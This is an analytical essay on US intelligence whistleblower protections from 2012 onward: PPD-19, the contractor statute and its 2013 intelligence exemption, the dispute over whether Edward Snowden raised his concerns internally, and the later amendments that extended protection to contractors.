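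Part A does not cover some dismissals, because the directive preserves several special powers to remove people on national security grounds. Under its last section, the directive also creates no right enforceable in court. Orr, in *Where We Stand on President Obama’s “Policy Directive” on National Security Whistleblowers*, argued on behalf of the National Whistleblowers Center that these features made staff worse off than before. That seems too strong, since staff previously had no explicit protection against reprisals through security clearance decisions and no panel to appeal to. Orr also wrote that agency heads could use one of the special powers, section 7532 of title 5, to fire any whistleblower at will. But the exception for section 7532 applies only if the official who holds the power personally decides that other procedures would be inconsistent with national security, and promptly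 notifies the inspector general. The directive attaches no such conditions to section 1609 of title 10, which covers defence intelligence staff and so matters most at the NSA.

Orr's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the head of the agency accused of reprisal makes the final decision and nobody outside the agency can overrule it. The government could have arranged this differently, as it did for the FBI. When an FBI agent alleges reprisal, the Justice Department holds the hearing and the Deputy Attorney General makes the final decision. Orr noted that the department had ruled for whistleblowers over the Bureau's strenuous objections.

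### What a contractor employee got

Contractors held 483,263 top-secret clearances in 2012, according to The Intercept, but the directive does not mention contractors. It protects an "employee" throughout and does not define the word.

Part A gives contractor employees very little protection because it restricts only officers and employees of government departments, and a manager at Booz Allen is neither. Alan Chvotkin of the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, said that "contractors are not employees" in Government Executive's *Intel Contractors’ Whistleblower Rights Are a Work in Progress* (2013). Devine told the same publication that White House aides thought the president had the authority to cover contractors, perhaps by defining a government employee broadly, but nothing in the text of Part A does so.

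Sources disagree about whether Part B protected contractor employees. Perry analysed the directive for Congress in October 2014 and concluded that its protections did not appear to extend to them. John Mahoney, a lawyer who led a firm's national security practice, said in a radio interview soon after Snowden's leaks that the directive did not cover contractor employees, though he still advised them to report to the officials it lists (Dawkins, Federal News Radio). PEN America's *Secret Sources* (2015) reads the directive as protecting a contractor employee's clearance but not their job.

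The wording of Part B favours PEN America's view. The directive defines eligibility for classified information by reference to two older executive orders. One, from 1960, concerns the protection of classified information in industry, and would be an odd order to cite in a rule that applied only to civil servants. The other, the White House's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), expressly includes contractors and subcontractors in its definition of an employee. But the directive uses these orders to define eligibility, not who is an employee, and Perry's summary does not cover the point.

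Later official practice also gives some support to the clearance-only reading. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016) expressly bars reprisal against contractors through their security clearances. But it attributes this to amendments made to conform with later law and guidance, so it can't by itself settle what the 2012 text meant.

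In mid-2013 the administration had not decided how far to protect contractors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence told the Center for Public Integrity in an unsigned statement that the executive branch was "evaluating the scope" of their protection. On 9 August, Obama nevertheless told reporters that he had signed an order protecting intelligence whistleblowers well before Snowden's leaks, and that "there were other avenues available". When Government Executive asked about this, Dan Meyer, who oversaw whistleblowing across the intelligence agencies, acknowledged "some miscommunication" about contractors and said their status would not be known until the final rules appeared in October.

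The White House defended the president by pointing to other protections, including a 1982 Defense Department regulation and federal laws "specifically referenced in the directive". The directive refers to the 1998 Act, which lets contractor employees file complaints but gives them no remedy for reprisal. It doesn't cite section 2409 of title 10, the statute that did protect the staff of defence contractors. Congress had already voted to remove intelligence contractors from that statute.

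### The contractor laws of 2008 and 2013

Section 2409 dates from 1986 but was narrow until Congress rewrote it in the defence authorisation act for 2008. Senator Claire McCaskill, who was behind the changes, saw whistleblowers as the best way to stop waste and fraud in military contracting. The law also covered contractors at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, because both agencies are part of the Defense Department. It did not cover CIA contractors, although Congress temporarily protected contractors paid from the 2009 economic stimulus, including the CIA's.

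Under the US Code's *Contractor employees* (2010), a contractor employee who suffered reprisal could complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. Unless the complaint was frivolous, the inspector general had 180 days to investigate, or longer if the employee agreed to an extension. The head of the agency then had 30 days to deny relief or order the company to provide a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay. If the agency head denied relief, or issued no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

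This was more than any civil servant at the NSA had. Of the internal channels open to the agency's workforce, only this one clearly offered a remedy from outside the employer. Critics had predicted a flood of lawsuits, but the Project on Government Oversight's *Busting the Myth of Whistleblower Protections for IC Contractors* counted only 25 cases from 2008 to 2012. That figure covers all defence contractors, so it is weak evidence of how many intelligence contractors used the law. The low count could also mean that few people knew they could sue. Chvotkin said that many employees of intelligence contractors did not even know which agency had issued their contract.

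In 2012 McCaskill proposed extending similar rights to all government contractors, and the Senate agreed. House and Senate negotiators kept most of the extension in the defence authorisation act for 2013 but excluded intelligence contractors, including those the 2008 law already protected. Devine said Rogers had insisted on the exclusion as a condition of covering other contractors. Rogers's staff did not respond to *Government Executive*'s request for comment. He had told *The Washington Post* in June 2013 that "true whistleblowers" already had strong protections, because they could go to inspectors general, ombudsmen and the intelligence committees. But being able to complain to them does not stop a company from firing someone for doing so.

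Under the amended text in the US Code (2012), the law does not apply to a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee discovered the information while working for such an agency. The law would therefore not protect an analyst who reported ordinary overbilling in an NSA contract, or one who objected to surveillance.

Accounts differ on when intelligence contractors lost their rights. The Project on Government Oversight gives 2012 as the last year of protection, while PEN America dates the change to January 2013, when Obama signed the act. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013) is the better authority because it is the official rule that put the amendments into effect. It describes the intelligence exemption as new and gives the effective date as 1 July 2013, the same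 date a spokeswoman for the Pentagon's inspector general gave Government Executive. The department also encouraged contracting officers to add the new rules to older contracts when making major modifications, which suggests that the rules did not automatically apply to all of them.

The 2008 protection was therefore still in force in May 2013, as the table shows.

| | Section 2409 in May 2013 | Section 2409 from 1 July 2013 |
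|---|---|---|
| NSA contractors | Covered | Excluded for anything related to intelligence activities or found during intelligence work |
| Subcontractors' staff | Not mentioned | Covered, outside intelligence |
| Subjects | Gross mismanagement of a defence contract or grant; gross waste of defence funds; breach of law related to a defence contract or grant; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same, plus abuse of authority and breach of rules or regulations related to a contract or grant |
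| Recipients | Members of Congress and committee staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, authorised agency and Justice Department officials | Broadly the same, plus courts, grand juries and the company's own managers responsible for misconduct |
| Remedy | Order to the company, then a jury trial | The same, with new time limits |

The older law's main weakness, shown in the row on subjects, was that it dealt with procurement. A breach of law counted only if it was "related to a Department of Defense contract", and the statute's examples are competing for a contract and negotiating one. Reports of waste or false billing clearly qualified. An employee who thought the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records illegally could argue that the collection was the work the contract paid for, but a court might well have rejected that argument.

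The law was more generous than the directive in one respect, protecting reports made directly to a member of Congress without going through the agency head first. However, it did not permit sharing classified information with anyone not authorised to receive it, and the 2013 amendments stated expressly that they created no such right.

### Robert Litt's explanation

Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, defended the gap in contractors' protection at an American Bar Association conference in November 2015. He said a contractor employee "isn't working for the government", and that under the law at the time the government could not simply decide whether a company could fire one. The Intercept reported that he called the problem "complicated". He pointed out that a 2014 directive already barred the government from revoking contractors' clearances in reprisal.

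Litt was right about the law at the time, but that law resulted from a change Congress had made two years earlier. The 2008 provision did not require the government to be the employer. It forbade a company to fire someone for a protected report and let the Defense Department order the company to reinstate them. Legislatures restrict how private companies treat their staff in many other ways, and Litt did not explain why this restriction would be harder to apply in intelligence.

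The government could also ban reprisal through its contracts, since it sets the terms a company must accept to win the work. The Department of Defense already has a standard clause that requires contractors to inform their employees in writing of their whistleblower rights and to impose the same duty on subcontractors. That clause only gives notice of rights that come from the statute, but the department could add a similar clause that bans reprisal. An agency that discovered a breach could then enforce the contract, though the dismissed employee might still need a law that let them sue.

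Meyer gave a stronger reason for caution in 2013. Because a contractor's case could end in a jury trial, he said, there were "huge concerns about taking classified material into court". The difficulty is real, since an employee can hardly prove they reported a secret programme without some evidence about it. But it is a better reason for special court procedures, or a tribunal whose members have clearances, than for leaving people without a remedy. Supporters of the 2008 law also said it had caused no harm to national security in five years, though there had been too few cases to test it thoroughly.

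Litt's superior, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper, supported restoring contractors' rights despite the problem. In September 2015, McCaskill asked him whether her bill to do so should go forward. "Absolutely, Senator," he replied, adding that people needed protection if they were to use official channels. Congress extended protection to intelligence contractors in January 2018.

### Two analysts at the same desk

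Suppose two analysts share a desk at the NSA in May 2013. One works for the agency and the other for a private company. Both report to the Pentagon's inspector general that a surveillance programme they work on is illegal. They send their evidence securely and do not talk to the press, but their managers find out.

If the NSA fires its employee for the report, it violates Part A of the directive, which has been in force since October. But *DoD Implementation of Presidential Policy Directive 19* (2013) applies the new review process only to personnel actions taken on or after 8 July 2013. The employee can complain to the inspector general under the older law, as Drake did, but cannot demand a review under the directive or go to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

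If the company fires its analyst, Part A does not apply. The analyst can file a complaint under section 2409 and argue that the illegal programme is "related to" the company's contract, but has a poor chance of success. In May 2013, the company's analyst would have had better protection than the civil servant if both had instead reported that the company was billing the NSA for work it had not done. The company's analyst could have sought reinstatement and eventually a jury trial, while the civil servant would have had neither.

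**Loss of clearance.** Government officials decide who keeps a clearance, so the two analysts are in similar positions here. Part B forbids reprisal against the civil servant and, on the better reading, against the contractor employee. Neither can yet use the review process that Part B provides for. Both can contest the decision through ordinary clearance appeals, but until July the directive's implementing rules do not require whoever hears the appeal to consider whether the decision was a reprisal.

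The civil servant will lose their job along with the clearance, though the company might in theory find its analyst other work. Section 2409 offers the analyst little help even if the report was about fraud, because the orders and lawsuits it allows are against the company and can't make the government restore a clearance. The NSA could also ask the company to take the analyst off the contract without touching the clearance, leaving the company with no work for them. The 2013 amendments forbid reprisal at an official's request in most circumstances, but they exclude this analyst.

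The panel of inspectors general hears appeals only from people who have completed a review under Part A or Part B. Neither analyst can obtain that review in May, so neither can appeal. The contractor employee can go to court if the report fell within section 2409, but the civil servant has no equivalent right.

The exemption for intelligence contractors took effect on 1 July that year, and the Pentagon's review process opened on 8 July. A civil servant fired in August could have the case reviewed by the Pentagon's inspector general, or by another inspector general under the Pentagon's supervision and outside the employee's chain of command. The employee had to show that the report was probably a factor in the dismissal. The agency then had to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. An employee who succeeded received only a recommendation, which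 the agency head could reject. A contractor employee newly subject to the exemption had no comparable review of a dismissal, and could get a review of a lost clearance only if officials accepted that Part B covered contractors.

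## What Snowden reported, and the dispute about it

In the spring of 2013, a contractor employee who objected to NSA surveillance had little protection against dismissal, and Edward Snowden has often given that as a reason for taking documents to journalists. He has also said that he raised his concerns at work and nobody acted on them. The NSA and the House intelligence committee say they found no evidence of this. The one written query investigators found dates from April 2013, four months after Snowden first contacted a journalist.

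### His reasons for going outside

In *Edward Snowden’s Written Testimony to the European Parliament*, Snowden (2014) told the Parliament's inquiry into mass surveillance that he had exhausted every avenue before going public. He wrote that, as an employee of a private company, he had no protection under whistleblower law, and that Presidential Policy Directive 19 "exempted Intelligence Community contractors such as myself". He was broadly right that he had no protection against dismissal, but he left out an older law for defence contractors, which was still in force but covered only complaints connected with a contract. The directive may also have protected his security clearance.

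He also pointed to Thomas Drake, William Binney and Kirk Wiebe, whose homes the FBI had searched after they complained about the NSA's Trailblazer programme. He wrote that colleagues who warned him not to "rock the boat" feared the same treatment. Binney and Wiebe are better examples for his argument, because Drake had also talked to a newspaper, which Snowden didn't mention. He had already cited Drake and Binney in an online question-and-answer session with The Guardian in June 2013, days after he identified himself, when he argued that harsh treatment of such people only leads to larger and more skilful leaks.

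In October 2013, Snowden told The New York Times that the NSA's internal checks did not work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden says 'zero percent chance' that Russia, China have gotten NSA docs* quotes his explanation: "You have to report wrongdoing to those most responsible for it." He said he would have been "discredited and ruined" if he had tried to report internally. In his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, he went further and argued that when wrongdoing has become part of how an organisation works, its proper channels are a trap for dissenters.

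Snowden also objected to the secrecy itself in the same newspaper interview, which DW's *Snowden* covered too. He said that even an invasive and immoral programme could have some legitimacy if the public had knowingly accepted it, but that a programme run in secret could not. Manning had told her judge something similar about the war logs. A better law could have protected Snowden's job and perhaps spared him Drake's ordeal, but it could not have given the public a say, because a complaint to an inspector general stays as secret as the programme it concerns.

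### What he says he told colleagues

Snowden gave his most detailed account to Barton Gellman of The Washington Post, whose December 2013 interview also appears as TRANSCEND Media Service's *Edward Snowden, after Months of NSA Revelations, Says His Mission’s Accomplished* (2013). He said that from October 2012 he took his misgivings to two superiors in the NSA's Technology Directorate, two more at its Threat Operations Center in Hawaii, and 15 other co-workers. He showed them BOUNDLESSINFORMANT, an internal tool that mapped how much data the agency was collecting, and asked how the public would react if it were on the front page. He said many were troubled and several did not want to know any more.

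"How is that not reporting it?" Snowden asked Gellman. Telling the four superiors was reporting if they were in his own chain of command, since a supervisor is an official channel, but showing a map to a coworker was not. Snowden did not start work at the Threat Operations Center until late March 2013, so if the two superiors there were his own, he probably spoke to them after he had contacted journalists.

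Three months later, Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported the programmes to "more than ten distinct officials". He has not named them, and none has come forward. The lack of confirmation is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because anyone at the NSA who had heard his doubts and done nothing had good reason to keep quiet. But he copied an enormous number of the agency's files and has never published an email in which he complained.

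### The email and the NSA's search

In April 2014 Snowden told Vanity Fair that he had put some of his concerns in emails to the NSA's lawyers and its oversight and compliance staff. He challenged the agency to deny it. He repeated the claim to NBC News, and on 29 May, the morning after the broadcast, officials decided to release the only email they thought relevant.

Snowden sent the email on 5 April 2013 through an "email us" link on the general counsel's internal website. He was taking a course on the rules that protect Americans' communications, and a slide seemed to rank executive orders equally with laws passed by Congress. "This does not seem correct," he wrote, adding that his understanding was that an order could not override a statute. An NSA lawyer replied on the next working day that he was right, although executive orders do have the force of law. She invited him to call if he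 wanted to discuss it further. He filed her answer and did not reply.

The question mattered because Executive Order 12333 governs much of the NSA's overseas collection, and lawyers had argued since 2001 over whether a president could use his own authority to exceed the limits Congress had set on surveillance. When the email was released, Snowden said it was incomplete. He said the compliance office had told him that a classified order could take precedence over an act of Congress, and that he had also raised the NSA's practice of breaking into the links between internet companies' data centres. The released email contains neither point. In it, he asks a short, correct question about a training slide and names no programme.

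Robert Litt, the intelligence director's lawyer, was at first unsure that the email would help the government. He wrote to colleagues that it was not "a home run refutation", and that one could argue it was "technically true" that the email raised concerns about the NSA's interpretation of its authorities. He changed his mind within two hours. VICE News made the exchange public in 2016 in *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns*, which drew on more than 800 pages obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. VICE disclosed that one of the story's contributors ran a blog that had received money from a foundation on whose board Snowden sat.

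The documents added two contacts to the record. In August 2012, while working for the contractor Dell, Snowden helped compliance staff with a faulty document template. A training officer also remembered an upset man coming to her desk to complain that trick questions had made him fail a test on Section 702, the law that allows the NSA to target foreigners abroad. She later realised he was Snowden and dated the visit to between 5 and 12 April 2013, the same week as the email. By her account, he did not object to the surveillance. VICE doubted that Snowden really cared about a failed test when he was about to leave with the agency's secrets, but this is a guess, and he declined to answer VICE's detailed questions.

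The documents' account of the NSA's search is more damaging to the agency. On 24 May, five days before the release, its general counsel asked for confirmation that no other emails existed. An official replied that they could not give him "100% assurance", and he was still seeking it hours before the release. The agency's security staff later said the search covered all the emails "which we have been able to obtain", and conceded that Snowden might have had conversations that nobody recorded. The searchers had defined a concern as a "worried feeling or state of anxiety about NSA programs", which might exclude a calm legal query. Five days after the release, a senior official apologised to the NSA's director for telling him that the email was the only contact.

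The agency had also known since at least March 2014 that some co-workers remembered discussing the Constitution and online privacy with Snowden. Its counterintelligence chief decided these conversations did not count, because nobody recalled Snowden mentioning a specific programme. That reading is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the NSA's statement three months earlier that it had found no evidence he had brought these matters "to anyone's attention".

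Snowden read the documents as proof that he had raised constitutional concerns. In a post reported by VICE News, he also suggested that the NSA might have destroyed records, but nothing in the documents shows that it did. Two lawyers who had worked on national security in government criticized the VICE story. Cordero (2016), in *Vice. Snowden. Fantasy*, wrote that after three readings she still could not find support for the headline's claim that Snowden tried to tell the NSA about surveillance. Hennessey (2016) made much the same complaint in *VICE's Vice*. They were right about the headline, but VICE did establish that the NSA had sounded more certain in public than its staff were in private.

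### The House committee's review

The House Intelligence Committee spent two years on its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which members of both parties approved unanimously. The review found no evidence that Snowden had made any official effort to express concern, "legal, moral, or otherwise", about intelligence activities to an oversight official. He had not gone to the inspectors general of the NSA, the Pentagon or the intelligence community, or to either intelligence committee.

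The House members were well placed to know whether Snowden had contacted their own committee, and he has never said that he went to an inspector general or to Congress. Their review is much weaker evidence about his conversations with co-workers and supervisors. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department considered a likely witness. They also did not interview his co-workers or supervisors at the NSA, and instead spoke to officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with them.

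Even this second-hand evidence is mixed. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that no co-worker or supervisor recalled Snowden raising concerns about the legality or morality of intelligence activities. But nine pages earlier in the same report, a colleague from one of his first NSA postings remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance and had no business obtaining data from people's personal computers. A colleague in Hawaii remembered that Snowden had defended Manning but did not believe the NSA was violating Americans' privacy and had no qualms about its work. Perhaps Snowden was franker with some people than with others. The committee also dated the visit to the training officer's desk to June 2012, but her written account from 2014 puts it in April 2013, when he is known to have been taking courses in Maryland.

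The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) explained the leak differently, calling Snowden a "disgruntled employee". In June 2012 he installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. When a manager sent round a sarcastic email, Snowden replied to everyone on it and copied in an executive several levels higher. He was reprimanded and apologised, and about three weeks after the reprimand he began copying files in bulk.

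The timing suggests that the quarrel over the patch played a part, but the manager had accepted the apology, and one such quarrel is a weak reason to give up a career and a country. The reprimand may matter more for what Snowden learned from it about his position. The NSA employee who managed his contract wrote that "under no circumstances will any contractor call out or point fingers" at a government manager. She meant disputes over computers, but a contractor employee who read that could easily have concluded that he shouldn't criticize government managers on other subjects either.

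Snowden had also sought help from an inspector general years before he leaked. In 2006, at 23 and newly employed by the CIA, he surveyed his fellow trainees about morale and pay and sent the results to one of the agency's ten most senior executives. His supervisors called him in for what he described as hostile counselling sessions, and he asked the CIA's inspector general to protect him from "reprisal for speaking truth to power". An official answered within a day and referred him to the ombudsman. He then withdrew the request, saying the matter had been "addressed". When he later did not go to an inspector general about surveillance, it wasn't because he didn't know the office existed, and this episode suggests it wasn't because he was timid.

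### What Gellman found wrong

Gellman attacked the review's public summary the day after its release, in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He was not a neutral critic. Snowden had given him documents, and he was writing a book about them. But he had checked some of the committee's claims against records:

- **Army discharge.** The committee wrote that Snowden left training with shin splints, not the broken legs he had claimed. Gellman had seen Army papers with a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shins.
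- **Education.** The committee wrote that Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma. Gellman gave the diploma's number, its date in June 2004 and the test score, 3550 against a pass mark of 2250.
- **Performance reviews.** The committee accused Snowden of doctoring his evaluations at the CIA. According to Gellman, he had his supervisor's permission to demonstrate a security flaw, and changed only how the page looked.
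- **The number of files.** The committee put the theft at 1.5 million documents. Gellman quoted intelligence chiefs who said they could only assume that he took everything he had been able to reach.

The full review, released in December 2016, supported him on some of these points. The doctoring of the evaluation turned out to be "manipulating the font". In a footnote, the members acknowledged that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen records of the diploma, but they pointed out that Snowden had written in 2006 that he didn't have one. In another footnote, they conceded that untreated shin splints can become stress fractures.

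Gellman did accept one charge of dishonesty: Snowden had invented a medical absence to cover his departure for Hong Kong. He did not dispute the finding that Snowden had made no official complaint, but said the protections the committee described were largely illusory. His corrections are a good reason to distrust the members' descriptions of Snowden when nobody else can check the source, but they don't show that Snowden made an official complaint.

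### When he decided to leak

The order of events matters more than any one document.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Reprimand over the software patch | House Intelligence Committee, from emails |
| 12 July 2012 | Snowden begins copying files in bulk | House Intelligence Committee, from an NSA timeline |
| October 2012 | He begins telling superiors and co-workers of his misgivings | Snowden alone |
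| Early December 2012 | He writes to the journalist Glenn Greenwald | Greenwald; Snowden agrees that he was contacting reporters by then |
| January 2013 | He contacts the filmmaker Laura Poitras | Poitras and Greenwald; the NSA |
| March 2013 | Director of National Intelligence James Clapper testifies to the Senate; Snowden joins Booz Allen | Public record; House Intelligence Committee |
| 5 April 2013 | He emails the general counsel's office | The email itself |
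| 19 May 2013 | He flies to Hong Kong | House Intelligence Committee |

When Snowden approached Greenwald, he used a false name and asked for an encryption key so that he could send documents securely. An NSA special agent noted that Snowden's April email came four months later, and concluded that it was not evidence that he had tried official channels first. The agent was right about the email. By then Snowden was well advanced in planning to leak, although it isn't clear whether he had handed over any documents, so he could still have turned back.

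The same dates undermine another of Snowden's explanations, that Clapper's testimony was his "breaking point". On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked Clapper in public whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper falsely answered, "No, sir." The testimony may have removed Snowden's last doubts, but it can't have prompted his plan, which was already at least three months old. Snowden also told the South China Morning Post in June 2013 that he had accepted the Booz Allen job because it gave him access to lists of computers the NSA had hacked.

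It is less clear whether Snowden talked to colleagues before he decided to leak. If the talks began in October 2012, as he says, they came before he wrote to Greenwald, and he may have been looking for a reason to stay. The committee dates his first copying to before those talks, but copying is weaker evidence of intent than a letter to a journalist. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, which is why the downloads set off no alarm. In his memoir he says he built a system called Heartbeat, which gathered documents from across the intelligence networks for colleagues to read, and that most of what he leaked came through it. He could have begun collecting documents for work and decided to leak them some months later. Either way, he seems to have decided in the second half of 2012.

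### Obama's "other avenues"

At a press conference on 9 August 2013, President Obama gave the best-known version of the argument that Snowden should have reported internally. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President in a Press Conference*, he began with the concern that leaking had been the only way to inform the public, then referred to Presidential Policy Directive 19 and said that there had been other avenues for someone "whose conscience was stirred". But none of the recipients listed in the directive could have released the information to the public, so those avenues would not have met that concern.

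The House members were more careful than the president had been in arguing that whistleblower protections covered Snowden. They cited the 1998 Act and wrote that the committee routinely received disclosures from contractors under it, though they conceded that it does not explicitly forbid reprisal. They also cited a 1982 Defense Department regulation that requires staff and contractors to report questionable intelligence activities, and requires senior leaders to "ensure that no adverse action is taken" against an employee who does. The official in charge of whistleblowing across the intelligence agencies had advised the committee that the regulation applied to Snowden.

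The regulation is the best evidence on Obama's side because it covers Snowden's objection that an intelligence activity might be illegal. Its weakness is enforcement, since it gives instructions to the department's leaders, and the committee identified no way for a contractor employee to get a job back if Booz Allen or the NSA ignored it.

The third law the members cited, for defence contractors, weakens their argument more than it supports it. They wrote that Snowden was "likely" covered, but then that he had made no claim about a contract and objected to surveillance "on policy and constitutional grounds". Being covered as an employee would have been of little use to Snowden if the law did not protect what he wanted to say.

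He would also have had to know about these rules. In March 2014 General Keith Alexander, who had led the NSA throughout Snowden's time there, had to ask his deputy whether there was a whistleblower procedure for contractors. The VICE News documents show that before the leaks, the inspector general's regular notices to staff invited reports of waste, fraud, mismanagement and abuse of authority. No notice told them to report possible violations of law until 2014. While preparing talking points for the White House, NSA officials drafted a claim that the inspector general briefed new recruits, then learned that the briefings had not started. They wrote that someone in Snowden's position would have had to take a course on reporting concerns, but they did not say that he had taken it.

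So Obama was right that Snowden could have sent a complaint to someone, but wrong to suggest that the directive made it safe to do so. He also said that day that, without the leaks, the review he had already called for would have been less exciting, but "we would have gotten to the same place". That is hard to believe, because the programme had operated in secret for years with his administration's support. Wyden, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, had known about it but could not tell the public. His spokesman told VICE that agency leaders, inspectors general and the oversight committees had all been aware of mass surveillance, "but the problem was not fixed until it became public".

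### Would protection have kept him inside?

Wyden's point also counts against the opposite claim, that Snowden would have reported internally if the law had protected him. Suppose that in 2012 a contractor's employee could have reported any surveillance programme to an inspector general, and could have taken the company to a jury trial if it fired him. Snowden's main target was the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which covered the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls but not what they said. An inspector general investigating it would have found that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and at that time heard only the government's side, had approved the programme repeatedly since 2006, in orders signed by more than a dozen judges. The inspector general would also have found that the executive branch had briefed the intelligence committees.

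Given those court orders, the inspector general could easily have dismissed a complaint as a policy disagreement, which the 1998 Act excludes. If the complaint had still gone to Congress, it would have reached members who already knew about the surveillance. Snowden could have kept his job and received a prompt, courteous answer, and still had the same objection.

Snowden had a reasonable legal argument. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorised the programme. The law let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges held that this could not mean everyone's records. They also found that in 2011 the House intelligence committee had not passed the government's briefing papers on to other members, so many of the representatives who voted to renew the law did not know how the NSA was using it. In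 September 2020 a second appeals court, in California, agreed in *United States v. Moalin* that the programme had been illegal and said it might well have been unconstitutional. The court nevertheless upheld the convictions in the case, in which Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had been found guilty of sending money to a Somali terrorist group. Snowden had told the European Parliament that the programme's greatest success was catching a taxi driver over $8,500.

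Both rulings depended on the leak. The American Civil Liberties Union could sue because The Guardian had published an order requiring a branch of Verizon, the group's phone company, to hand over customers' records. Moalin learned that the programme had played a part in his case when officials publicly cited his case to defend the NSA. If Snowden could have reported to someone outside the agencies with the power to bring the question before a court that heard both sides, that court might have reached the same answer in secret. Nobody had that role, and a law against reprisal would not have created it.

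Other complaints would have fitted the rules better. The 1998 Act lists lying to Congress as an urgent concern, so Snowden could have reported Clapper's answer to Wyden, although Wyden already knew the true answer when he asked. The break-ins to Google's and Yahoo's links are a stronger example. The NSA believed it needed no permission from Congress or a court to collect that data overseas, and Snowden alleged that the agency used Executive Order 12333 to avoid reporting such operations to Congress. If he was right, a protected complaint could have given the committees new information. Better protection had the most chance of changing what happened with a complaint like this, but there is no record that Snowden tried to make one.

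It is unclear how much Snowden's status as a contractor influenced him. According to the House committee, he applied for civil service posts at the NSA in late 2012, and the agency's hacking unit offered him one at about $70,000 a year. He thought he deserved nearly $120,000 and turned the offer down. As a civil servant he would have had the directive's new protection against dismissal, which he later complained of lacking. That protection was weak in its first months, so he may not have valued it. Still, someone whose main aim was to report safely might have hesitated to decline the job.

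Much of what Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' phone calls. The House committee wrote that the vast majority of the files concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes, and that his download tools collected whatever they could reach, whether or not it concerned privacy. By August 2016, journalists had published less than a tenth of one per cent of the number of files the committee estimated he had taken. Snowden has said that he left responsible reporters to choose what to publish. That may excuse the breadth of the copying, but a complaint about surveillance would not have needed most of those files as evidence.

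Even the published stories about surveillance often described spying that American law allows. In his testimony, Snowden confirmed reports of operations by the NSA or its partners against the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, the SWIFT banking network, the United Nations and UNICEF. He thought such operations were wrong. But if someone had asked an American inspector general about spying on foreign organisations abroad, the inspector general would probably have found no breach of American law to investigate, however well the law protected the person who asked.

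## How the law changed after 2014, and how the channels worked

In August 2013 an intelligence contractor could fire an employee for going to an inspector general, and the employee had no effective way to challenge the dismissal. Congress has since given contractor employees nearly the same formal protection as civil servants. But the law still gives neither group a clear right to take a reprisal case to court, and since January 2025 President Trump has dismissed many of the inspectors general the system depends on.

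### From directive to statute

Any later president could have revoked Obama's 2012 directive. On 7 July 2014 Congress put the directive's main protections into law through that year's intelligence authorisation act. The ban on dismissing, demoting or similarly punishing staff became section 3234 of title 50 of the US Code, and the ban on revoking their clearances in reprisal became section 3341(j).

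The new law went further than the directive in some respects. It protected a lawful report made directly to a member of an intelligence committee, while the directive had protected reports to Congress only if they were made through the 1998 procedure. Employees could report mismanagement without believing that it was gross. Someone appealing the loss of a clearance could keep their employment status until the appeal ended. But the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) notes that the section on clearances did not permit judicial review or give anyone a right to sue. Congress also kept exceptions to the ban on reprisal for dismissals under special national security powers. For example, the ban does not apply when the NSA fires an employee under section 1609 of title 10, provided the head of the agency tells the intelligence committees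 within 30 days.

Neither section mentioned contractors. Intelligence Community Directive 120, which put Obama's directive into practice, protected contractors' clearances but not their jobs. Senator Claire McCaskill introduced bills to close the gap in March 2015 and October 2017, but the Senate intelligence committee took no action on either.

### The 2018 amendment and its repairs

Congress closed the gap on 19 January 2018, through section 110 of Public Law 115-118. The act's main purpose was to renew Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, whose use Snowden had helped to expose.

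*Selected Excerpts*, a compilation by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out the 2018 wording. Managers at a contractor or subcontractor may not dismiss, demote, suspend or transfer an employee, cut their pay or significantly change their working conditions in reprisal for a lawful report. The employee must reasonably believe that the report shows a breach of federal law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Reports can include evidence that a colleague shared classified information without permission, so the amendment protects employees who report a suspected leaker as well as those who agree with the leaker's objections and report them lawfully.

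The first version, from 2018, had two large gaps. First, it bound only the contractor's own staff, so an NSA official could press a company to drop an analyst without breaking the rule, although the company could not lawfully comply unless the official had the authority to order it and left the company no choice. Second, it did not protect reports to an ordinary supervisor, so the conversations Snowden says he had with his superiors would not have qualified unless an agency head had designated one of them to receive reports.

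Congress closed both gaps in 2022. The table compares the 2018 text with the current text, from the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*.

| | January 2018 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not retaliate against a contractor employee | Managers at contractors and subcontractors | The same, plus officials of the agency |
| What they may not do | Take a personnel action, or withhold one | The same, plus threats |
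| Protected recipients | The Director of National Intelligence; the Intelligence Community's inspector general; the head or inspector general of the contracting agency; the intelligence committees and their members | The same, plus supervisors in the employee's chain of command, and managers at the agency or the company who are responsible for the subject |
| Mismanagement | Only if gross | Any |
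| Enforcement | Left to the president | Left to the president, who must follow civil service procedures as far as possible |
| Right to sue | None | None |

The latest amendment noted in the Code, from December 2024, made only small wording changes. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which contains the following year's intelligence act, lists no section on whistleblowers in its table of contents.

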